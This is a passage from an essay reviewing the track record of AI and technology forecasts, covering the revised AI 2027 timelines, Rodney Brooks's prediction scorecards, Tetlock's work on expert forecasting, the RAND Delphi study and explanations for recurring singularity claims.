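Much of this was good practice. The authors named their evidence, published the low probability they had given it, and said their model had been wrong even though they did not yet know why. They also stated their exception in advance, although the meaning of "substantial" was open to argument.

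But the revision depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR's estimate covered a single company and its range went as low as 1.3, while Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up a month earlier. When a model gives an observation less than a 4 per cent chance, either may be wrong. Keeping only the simulations that fit METR's figure does not help to decide which, because it assumes that the figure is right. It also relies on a small, unusual set of simulations from a model that had just failed.

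The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but later became less comfortable with them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied only how far AI was automating AI research. An AI might become the best AI researcher in the world and still lack the data to master other professions. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the speed-up.

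Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He complains that many people were changing their minds belatedly, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing rapid internal progress.

Other forecasters changed their dates at about the same time. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. If several groups were reacting to the same METR report, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

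They did have reason to think that their earlier dates had been too late. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly everyone, himself included, had expected too little progress. He had predicted a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, but models reached 94 per cent by September. But company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. It would have been more accurate to assume that whatever they expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

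### Brooks marks his own scepticism

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a similar record of sceptical forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will have just turned 95. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is the seventh of these reviews.

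Most of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such predictions are correct even if the event never happens, so a forecaster could score well by choosing very late dates for everything. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, Brooks acknowledges that his dates for people on Mars now look wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark them "not wrong". He took a greater risk in predicting that by 2031 a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area so that driverless cars could use it, and he now says that this prediction is in grave danger.

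Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He originally meant cars that needed no human help, but he made the prediction harder to get right by also counting services like Waymo, whose staff can send instructions to a car remotely. He still marked it correct about eighteen months early, because Waymo served five cities in 2025, planned to serve ten in 2026 and would have to reach 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong.

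Brooks judged another of his taxi predictions more generously. In 2018 he said that before 2032 no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose where to get in and out, even in part of a major city. Waymo appears to offer this already. Brooks still claims to have been accurate. Because Waymo has remote staff, he puts it in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he predicted but differ underneath. His 2018 wording did not rule out remote help, so a strict grader would call the prediction too pessimistic.

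Brooks's good record is consistent with Todd's finding that people had underestimated AI. Many of Brooks's predictions are about machines that must move through streets, homes or space, where progress has been slow, while Todd looked at software and company revenues.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts about world politics. He later asked the experts to explain the results. Those who had been wrong often said that the event had almost happened or that only the timing was off. Others blamed an unforeseeable shock or said the conditions for their forecast had never been met. For example, an expert who had expected the Soviet Union to survive could argue that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 might have succeeded.

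Any of these defences can be true. Tetlock's evidence of bias was that experts used them far more when they had been wrong than when they had been right. Some experts had also said beforehand how much a given outcome should change their minds, and when the outcome went against them, they changed their minds by much less.

Kurzweil said he would still be "essentially correct" if a machine passed the Turing test four years late, which is the clearest example in AI of a forecaster counting a late prediction as correct. The same defense would also cover Simon's ten-year forecast about chess, which took forty years to come true.

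AI forecasters defend a missed prediction by saying it almost came true less often than political forecasters do. A few people's decisions can change the outcome of a coup or an election, but a technology that is twenty years late was not close to being on time. Moravec could fairly say that his early forecasts depended on heavy government spending, which never happened.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has a section headed "What I Nearly Got Wrong", an admission that Tetlock's successful experts rarely made.

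### *When Prophecy Fails* and its critics

The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a more extreme reaction in their 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, said beings from other planets had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue believers by flying saucer. The psychologists and their assistants joined her group and pretended to believe her.

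Neither the flood nor the saucer came. According to the book, Martin then announced that the group's faith had prevented the disaster, and members who had avoided reporters began looking for publicity and converts. Festinger explained this as a response to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Members who had given up jobs or possessions because of the prophecy could not easily admit that it was false, so they tried to reassure themselves by persuading others.

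In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged this account in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*, using newly unsealed archival papers. He found that Martin had recanted and that her group had stopped seeking converts and broken up. He also found that the researchers had influenced the group by inventing psychic messages, and that Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority. Kelly concluded that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it. If he is right, the case is not evidence that people become more committed when a prophecy fails.

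Few AI forecasters fit Festinger's account. When the early dates passed, McCarthy widened his range and Minsky admitted that the field had not come very far. Kurzweil comes closest, because he kept his 2029 date after the hardware forecast behind it had failed. But 2029 has not passed, and AI has improved so much that the date looks more plausible in 2026 than when he chose it.

The AI Futures Project called its best-known work AI 2027, which gave its members a strong reason to defend that year. But in 2025 they moved their dates later because progress was slower than they expected. They will face a harder test on 1 January 2028 if nobody has slowed AI development and there is still no superhuman AI researcher. They would then have to say whether METR's estimate was wrong or the speed-up was real but didn't continue.

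## What research on long-range forecasting has found

Since the 1960s, governments, companies and authors have published thousands of forecasts of technology twenty or thirty years ahead, and researchers have scored several large collections of them. The reported success rates range from 3 per cent to nearly 90 per cent. Some forecasters were better than others, but much of the difference comes from how researchers scored the forecasts.

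### How researchers score old forecasts

Berkeley and Kurzweil were generous in grading their own forecasts, so most researchers use a panel of specialists to decide which forecasts came true. Specialists know the subject, but they may also want their profession's forecasts to look good.

The judges need a rule for vague forecasts. Suppose 40 forecasts out of 100 clearly came true, 30 clearly failed, and 30 are too vague to tell. The success rate is 40 per cent if the judges count the vague ones as wrong, 57 per cent if they leave them out, and 70 per cent if they count them as right. The judges also have to decide whether a forecast that came true five years late counts as right.

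A success rate means little without a baseline, the score a simple rule would have earned on the same questions. Someone who predicts every January that no new country will build nuclear weapons that year will nearly always be right without knowing anything about the subject. Two common rules are to predict no change and to predict that the present trend will continue.

If forecasts include probabilities, researchers can also check their calibration, meaning whether events given 80 per cent happen about 80 per cent of the time. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless if they can't tell likely events from unlikely ones, so researchers often use the Brier score, which measures both. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64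 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. In this example, three people forecast the same ten events.

| Forecaster | Probability for five events, of which four happened | Probability for five events, of which one happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Carla | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, since half of the ten events happened, but only Ben's forecasts help anyone prepare. Carla expected the same events as Ben and was right eight times out of ten, but she scores worse than he does because she was certain both times she was wrong.

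### The RAND study of 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an early attempt to collect expert forecasts systematically. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people on behalf of the RAND Corporation, and 82 took part. About half of the participants worked for RAND or advised it. Six panels covered science, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

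Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi technique, in which panel members never meet. Each member fills in a questionnaire, the organisers report the spread of answers and the reasons for unusual ones, and members may then revise their answers. This keeps eloquent or famous members from swaying the others. The panels went through four rounds, about two months apart.

Gordon and Helmer asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. At least a quarter of the answers were "never". They thought the question was ambiguous, so they asked instead when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the next round, the median was 1990 and the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000.

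No machine could do this by 2000. Language models began to do well on such tests in the 2020s, about thirty years after the panel's final median date. The experts had become more confident and less accurate after seeing one another's answers. On the questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the spread of answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original size. Gordon and Helmer admitted that the feedback exerted "anonymous social pressure", so the smaller spread is not evidence that the experts had learned anything.

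The wording of a question also affected the forecasts. The science panel's median date for the popular use of drugs to control personality was 2050. Gordon and Helmer then specified non-narcotic drugs in wide and socially accepted use, and the median fell to 2000 and then to 1983. Whether 1983 was right depends on whether tranquillisers and antidepressants count as drugs that control personality.

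Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' medians into descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000.

| Year | What the panels expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 4.3 billion people | 4.8 billion |
| 1984 | Organ transplants in common use | Largely true |
| 1984 | Automatic translation helping people to communicate worldwide | Only narrow systems, such as METEO for weather bulletins |
| 1984 | A permanent base on the Moon | None by 2026 |
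| 2000 | 5.1 billion people | 6.2 billion |
| 2000 | Correction of some hereditary defects through molecular engineering | About right: French doctors reported an early success with gene therapy that year |
| 2000 | Power from controlled nuclear fusion | No fusion power station by 2026 |
| 2000 | Machines with high IQs | Not by 2000 |
| 2000 | People on Mars | None by 2026 |

Surprisingly, von Foerster's doomsday formula came closer than the experts to the actual world population in 2000. Its forecast was 0.7 billion too high, while theirs was 1.1 billion too low. The formula became badly wrong soon afterward, so a forecast can do well at one date for reasons unrelated to its quality.

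The space forecasts depended on funding. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space panel agreed closely about the next 15 years, and attributed this to the firm timetable its members expected to keep. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, but Congress was already cutting the space budget, and the later items on the timetable never happened.

The panels were also too sure about timing. Answers varied widely between members, and the middle half generally covered about as many years as the median date lay ahead. For an event with a median of 2000, the middle half would run from about 1988 to 2024. But each member also gave the year by which they were 90 per cent sure that an event would happen, and this was typically only 1.8 times as far away as their 50 per cent year. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, the 90 per cent year is 3.3 times as far away. A member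 whose 50 per cent year was 20 years away would therefore have been 90 per cent sure after 36 years, instead of about 66. A ratio of 1.8 fits an engineering project with a schedule better than a discovery that nobody knows how to make.

Helmer later proposed a more modest standard. His 1970s paper *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* argues that a forecast is useful if it helps planners separate uncertainty they can reduce from uncertainty they can't. The RAND study partly meets this standard because it showed planners where experts disagreed, but the panel on the IQ machine does not, because the narrowing range hid the remaining uncertainty.

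### Why studies of technology forecasts disagree

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. It included home computers and pocket telephones, but also long human hibernation and artificial moons to light large areas at night. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) reported that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. The panel judged about 80 per cent correct in computing and communication, but no more than 50 per cent in any of the other eight fields.

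If "very likely" means about 80 per cent, Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated about computers and overconfident about everything else.

*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported a much more favourable result. Ten experienced military technologists judged forecasts by various writers, published in the 1990s, about military technology in 2020, and found them 76 per cent accurate on average. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) adds that the figure was 87 per cent for information technologies, such as sensors and electronic warfare, and 65 per cent for physical ones, such as vehicles and armour. When the judges asked only whether a forecast had pointed in a promising direction and whether engineers had made significant progress, 89 per cent passed. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*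 (Kott and Perconti, 2025) put the accuracy at 76 per cent or better, depending on how accuracy is defined.

Another set of military forecasts did much worse in a review, earning about a C overall. In 1992 the National Research Council had predicted developments in technology for the US Army, mostly about 15 years ahead. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army’s STAR21 Report*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) asked senior Army scientists to grade the 104 topics. The results split about evenly between forecasts that were about right, those that expected too much, those that were wrong, and developments that the Council had missed. The scientists thought the Council had expected too little in only a few areas, including computer memory.

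The forecasts in these two studies came from the same decade and the same field, and military scientists judged both sets. But Lyons and colleagues counted omissions. The worst was the World Wide Web, which nobody in the 1992 study had foreseen. Kott and Perconti scored only the statements forecasters had made, so failing to mention the web did not lower a forecaster's score.

The claims also differed in difficulty. One of Kott's examples, that some tank munitions would be laser-guided, is true if a single such weapon exists. Kahn and Wiener's innovations had to arrive by 2000, and many, such as hibernation, had no working prototype. Similar sets of forecasts can therefore score 76 per cent under one method and a C under another, and both results can be correct. Neither study compared its forecasters with a baseline, so neither shows how much of the success required skill.

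In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at all. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

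Quantitative methods fail when the trend changes. Kott calculated that the energy a weapon could direct at a target, relative to its own weight, doubled about every 60 years from 1300 until the 1830s and about every 15 years after that. Someone who extended the old trend from 1830 to 1890 would have expected weapons to become twice as powerful by this measure, but under the new trend they became 16 times as powerful.

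Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters put events too late as often as too early. This is compatible with the history of AI, in which the early forecasters were nearly always too optimistic, because researchers can measure a timing error only for an event that has happened. If ten forecasts name the year 2000, and by 2010 three of the events have happened before 2000, three after it and four not at all, the six measurable errors are evenly balanced even though seven of the ten forecasts were too early. Forecasts of human-level AI would have been left out of such measurements throughout the twentieth century because it had not happened.

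Three of these studies found that forecasts about computing were more accurate than others. Albright wondered whether Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of components on a chip, had made the field easier to predict. Fye and colleagues could not explain the pattern from their data. Another possible reason is that a new use for computers often needs only a program, while a new kind of aircraft needs a factory and a government willing to pay for it. Whichever explanation is right, the successful forecasts were mainly about faster machines and new uses for them. Herbert Simon and the panel that predicted a date for the IQ machine were also forecasting computers, but both were decades too early about machines that could reason.

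### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky and Dan Luu have disagreed about how well individual futurists did. Karnofsky used scores that the research group Arb and others had compiled for three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, most of whose forecasts were for at least 30 years ahead. Asimov got about half right, including his 1964 prediction that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Clarke's success rate was similar, though Karnofsky found his correct forecasts less impressive, and Heinlein's was nearer 35 per cent. Karnofsky concluded that the record looked "fine". He also thought it unfair to judge present AI forecasts by this record, because the writers had put much less work into theirs.

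Luu scored futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found almost no merit in their predictions. Besides Kurzweil's 7 per cent, he gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, and he found several others too vague to score. Kaku had said in 1997 that his forecasts would be better than other people's because he had interviewed more than 150 scientists. According to Luu, the writer Alvin Toffler tended to call a trend important just before it ended.

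Luu attributed poor predictions to forecasters applying one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. The forecasters he rated highly knew their own fields in detail and learned from their mistakes. However, he chose most of them from memory after finding no good forecasters on the Wikipedia list. Choosing successful forecasters after the event can include people who were just lucky, so his comparison only suggests why they succeeded.

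A success rate isn't a measure of foresight. Luu's review gave its highest score, 100 per cent, to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had mostly bet against other people's wild predictions. That is a good way to win bets, but we learn little from it about what the future will contain. Asimov was wrong half the time, but he attempted something harder.

Karnofsky and Luu judged different people by different standards. Getting half of the predictions right is impressive for a novelist guessing at details 50 years ahead, but poor for a planner who intends to spend money on every forecast. Luke Muehlhauser took an intermediate view in *Futurism's Track Record*, based on his impressions from reading many old predictions. He thought futurists had been far better than conventional opinion at seeing what would become technically possible, but that their dates were often too early and hardly anyone had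 foreseen the social consequences.

### Forecasts with probabilities

Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts because respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock asked 284 experts to estimate the probabilities of political and economic events, and by the early 2000s he had about 28,000 forecasts. The experts did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Events they called impossible or nearly so happened about 15 per cent of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen more than a quarter of the time.

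Most of those forecasts covered a few years. In 2023 Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski, Ville Satopää and Kevin Chen published results for forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The experts had estimated the chances that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders. Specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time.

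This is some of the best evidence that expert knowledge can help with forecasts 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and his colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. People who predict a singularity claim that change will become much faster than it has been, and knowledge of the past should help least with predictions of that kind.

Muehlhauser reviewed the wider evidence for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and found it weak. Few long-range forecasts were precise enough to score, and very few included probabilities. Researchers usually had no baseline, so they could not tell hard questions from easy ones. It was also unclear how hard the forecasters had tried to be accurate, since few expected anyone to check. The studies therefore did not show whether a careful forecaster today could predict well several decades ahead.

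AI has not removed the difficulty of long-range forecasting. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds of question. They can't easily test a current model on forecasts made in 1975, because its training data includes what happened afterward.

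### Forecasts of AI since 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts gave probabilities for a wide range of risks and technologies. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported the first findings, when 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later happened.

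| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four events were closely related, and a forecaster who underestimated the general pace of progress would have underestimated the chances of all four. It is therefore fairer to count the errors as one large mistake than as four. If the events had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

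The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The forecasters were therefore not cautious about all new technology.

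Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual superforecasters and experts did no better than formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such formulas. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

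Todd found the same underestimation in more recent forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, would be 23 per cent by the end of 2026. His prediction was well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion by July. Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of such a success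 by the end of 2027.

He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. If each improvement in a model doubles the odds that it answers a question correctly, a score of 2 per cent rises to 4, 8 and 14 per cent after the first three improvements, and to 25, 40 and 57 per cent after the next three. A forecaster who saw the first 12-point gain and expected another would predict 26 per cent, which is far too low, even though progress had not sped up.

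Some AI forecasts, by contrast, overestimated the pace of change. Todd's median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which now looks too high. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo put actual progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, but this figure depended on how they averaged the predictions. Grouping them by category gave 58 to 66 per cent, while counting each one separately gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

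### Whether benchmark forecasts help to predict social change

Forecasters can underestimate AI's test scores without underestimating its effect on society. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, even though their forecasts about mathematics were proving wrong.

Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would be able to do most office work by 2035, and a 25 per cent chance that, if it could, mass unemployment would follow by then. Leaving aside other causes, the chance of AI causing mass unemployment by 2035 was 5 per cent. If surprising test results raise the first figure to 80 per cent, the combined chance rises to 20 per cent. That result still depends on the 25 per cent estimate, which can't be checked with test scores because it concerns what employers, customers and governments will do.

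Revenue is better evidence than a test score, because it shows that people find AI worth paying for. But $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of the world's economic output. AI revenue could double several more times, beating every forecast, and still make little difference to the total.

There is some direct evidence that forecasts about society do worse than forecasts about AI's abilities. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026. The one that came true was the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures included two claims about society, that radiologists would become obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, but also one about ability, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are very few, and the anonymous website deliberately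 picks the loudest ones, which are probably worse than average.

Almost all of the RAND study's automation panel considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. Gordon and Helmer warned that a majority of people might become "economically useless". The panel was right that computers would spread to libraries, banks and air traffic control, but American unemployment was 4 per cent in 2000.

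In its forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy on short-range questions and views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The most and least accurate forecasters held similar views, and the correlations were all close to zero. Short-range accuracy therefore didn't help show whose long-range forecasts to trust. However, only 38 questions had been settled, many of them easy, so the comparison could have missed a weak link.

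More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. Several concern social change, such as the share of people in rich countries who are in the labour force and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

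## Why the claims keep returning

People have been forecasting thinking machines, the end of work and runaway progress for more than seventy years, although most of the dates they gave have passed. Critics tend to attribute the continued forecasts to religious longing, money or the appeal of a good story. Believers reply that computers are improving and that earlier forecasters just set their dates too early. We can test these explanations against the record because they have different implications.

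### Inherited religious hopes

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Geraci (2008) identified three elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. The writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected God to transform people so that they could live there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same elements in popular books on robotics and AI. Moravec and Kurzweil wanted to escape the limits of the body, looked forward to a paradise created by machines, and thought people would live in it by copying their minds into computers. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) found the same hope among more recent technologists.

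The predictions may also have a historical link to religion. Fisher and Severini cite the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, who took up Kurzweil's ideas after losing her Christian faith. She traced similar ideas to the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who proposed in 1949 that a global network of machines would merge human minds and lead humanity to union with God. Kurzweil has played along with comparisons to religion, answering "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

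But an idea's origin does not decide whether it is true. The physician Edward Jenner also promised deliverance from bodily suffering when he predicted in 1801 that vaccination would wipe out smallpox, and in the 1970s it did. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complains that mocking phrases such as "rapture of the nerds" make the whole debate look illegitimate without answering anyone's argument. He also points out that "singularity" can mean either that machines surpass people or that people merge with machines and overcome disease and ageing. Geraci's parallels fit the merger well, but they fit Good's argument about machines designing machines much less well, and Simon's forecast about chess hardly at all.

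AI Impacts found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how far away their predicted dates were. If the hope of escaping death determined the dates, older forecasters should name nearer ones. Religious hopes therefore don't seem to explain the dates, though they may help to explain why Kurzweil has such devoted readers.

### Money and attention

Some sociologists study what promises achieve before anyone knows whether they will come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, call this looking at the future instead of into it. Researchers often need money years before they have a product, so they describe what the product will do. The description attracts funds and helps people coordinate their work. Brown and Michael's main example was transplanting animal organs into people.

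Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe how promises about a technology can recur. A vague promise leads funders to set more specific requirements, researchers receive money to meet them, and the gap between promise and product may shrink with each round. Expectations can also rise and collapse, then rise again with almost the same content. If that happened in AI, the claims could return without any new evidence.

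"We're being whipsawed by our history," Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982, in an interview that Muehlhauser quotes. Winston said that when funding had been scarce, AI researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He feared that the new fad would raise romantic expectations and end in great disappointment, as had happened before, and within a few years it did. His testimony is good evidence that self-interest distorted some forecasts, because he was admitting a fault in his own field. But Winston also had an interest in AI funding, and he tried to lower expectations.

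Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies the explanation to today's AI companies. Ordinary hype fades when the product disappoints. In what he calls "deep hype", company leaders and investors promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time. Nobody can check such a promise, so the money keeps coming. This fits Altman's statement that humanity has passed an event horizon. It does not fit Amodei's forecast about office jobs, which gave a range of one to five years, because someone who wanted only to keep investors hopeful would do better to leave the timing vague.

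Some forecasters had no financial interest in their predictions. Henry Adams was a historian who predicted, before electronic computers existed, that progress would approach infinity. Others gave up work or risked money because of their concerns. Wiener turned away a corporation that wanted his help with automation. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped start the AI boom of the 2010s, left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

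Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who divides people who warn about AI into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists", such as chief executives who would profit if regulation kept new competitors out. He may be right about some of them, but he invests in start-ups that would profit from lighter regulation. Since people on both sides have something to gain, we can't tell from their motives whose forecast is right.

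Money can also distort what the public hears even when everyone is sincere. Suppose 100 researchers honestly forecast when human-level AI will arrive, the first expecting it in 1 year, the second in 2, and so on up to 100. If investors back the ten most optimistic, every funded laboratory has a leader who expects success within ten years, while the typical researcher expects it in about fifty. This explanation seems more plausible than widespread lying. But it suggests that company leaders should be the least accurate forecasters, and their recent record is better than that. Todd found that over 18 months they had been slightly too optimistic, while almost everyone else had expected too little progress.

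### A shared story

The social scientist Kling (1994) argued in *Reading "All About" Computerization* that many non-fiction writers on computers follow conventions as fixed as those of romantic comedy. In 1983, for example, the utopian writer Tom Stonier expected the new economy to eliminate "authoritarianism, war, and strife". In 1986, the anti-utopian Abbe Mowshowitz expected computers to impose factory discipline on clerks and gradually take away professionals' independence. Both men treated computers as the cause of social change, though they expected opposite results.

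Kling thought this left out four things:

- Conflict: utopians leave it out, and anti-utopians assume that one side has already won.
- Uneven knowledge: most people can use some features of a system and muddle through the rest.
- New problems: utopians expect more technology to solve any that technology creates, while anti-utopians often undervalue the technology's benefits.
- Contingency: both present one possible outcome as the only one.

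One of his examples is software for scheduling meetings. Whether it saved time depended on the office as well as the program. A reviewer in 1989 praised it for saving busy people a string of phone calls, and mentioned in passing that it was useless unless everyone kept their calendars up to date. The computer scientist Jonathan Grudin asked who would do that work. Managers called most of the meetings and had secretaries to keep their calendars. Their staff often neither called the meetings nor had secretaries, so the software gave them an extra chore for someone else's benefit.

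Kling's account helps explain why some forecasts about work failed. The Ad Hoc Committee of 1964 predicted mass unemployment based on the machines, while the National Commission also considered government spending and came closer to what happened. Kling's account explains much less about forecasts of what machines will be able to do, because a chess program can beat the world champion without any change in how an office is run.

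Kling thought utopian and dark stories were easy to grasp and influential because their causes were simple. In 1994 he found utopian writing far more common in North America. Dark stories have since become popular enough that Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic accounts of AI have done so well.

The statistician Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, thinks stories that contradict the "AI singularity" are less compelling, so fewer people develop them. In his own account, AI advanced quickly because researchers began to share data and code freely and to compete on public tests, and outsiders mistook the results for a mysterious new power. This explains much of the progress in the 2010s, but the leading companies have since kept many of their methods private and progress has not slowed, so open sharing can't be the whole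 cause.

### A disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini argue that the two sides disagree less about technology than about how history works. They call people who largely assume that AI will transform society "transformationalists", and divide both transformationalists and sceptics into strong and weak groups.

| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman) | It is likely, provided that present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible (Bostrom) |
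| Sceptics | Machines cannot be intelligent, or nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead (the philosophers John Searle and Margaret Boden) | Long-range forecasting is possible, but the transformationalists use the wrong curve (Modis) |

Three questions divide them:

1. Can there be intelligence without biology, and could we recognise it?
2. How far ahead is it reasonable to forecast technology?
3. Will technology grow exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate?

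The argument restarts after every success partly because neither side has to change its view. When a program beats a champion, a transformationalist sees another point on a rising curve, while a weak sceptic sees an S-curve nearing its limit.

Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025 that the answers to the three questions were "not liable to scientific proof", but evidence since then can help answer parts of all three. On intelligence, Fisher and Severini cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that AI trained on human behaviour would not do better than humans. In mathematics this was wrong, since by 2026 AI models had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. No such result can refute Searle's position, because he allowed that a machine might behave exactly as if it understood and still understand nothing.

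Researchers can measure how well people forecast ten or twenty-five years ahead. Acemoglu limited his economic estimates to ten years, so anyone can check them in 2034. Such measurements can't show whether Kurzweil is right to extend a pattern that he traces back to the Big Bang.

Fisher and Severini frame the question about growth in a way that makes it harder to test. In their account, a singularity follows if innovations grow faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up, and stagnation follows if the bottlenecks grow faster. Nobody has a unit for counting innovations or bottlenecks. Separate measures are available, but they conflict, and they don't show what will happen in 2060. METR estimated in 2026 that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, while American productivity was still growing at an ordinary rate.

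### A real trend, with dates that were too early

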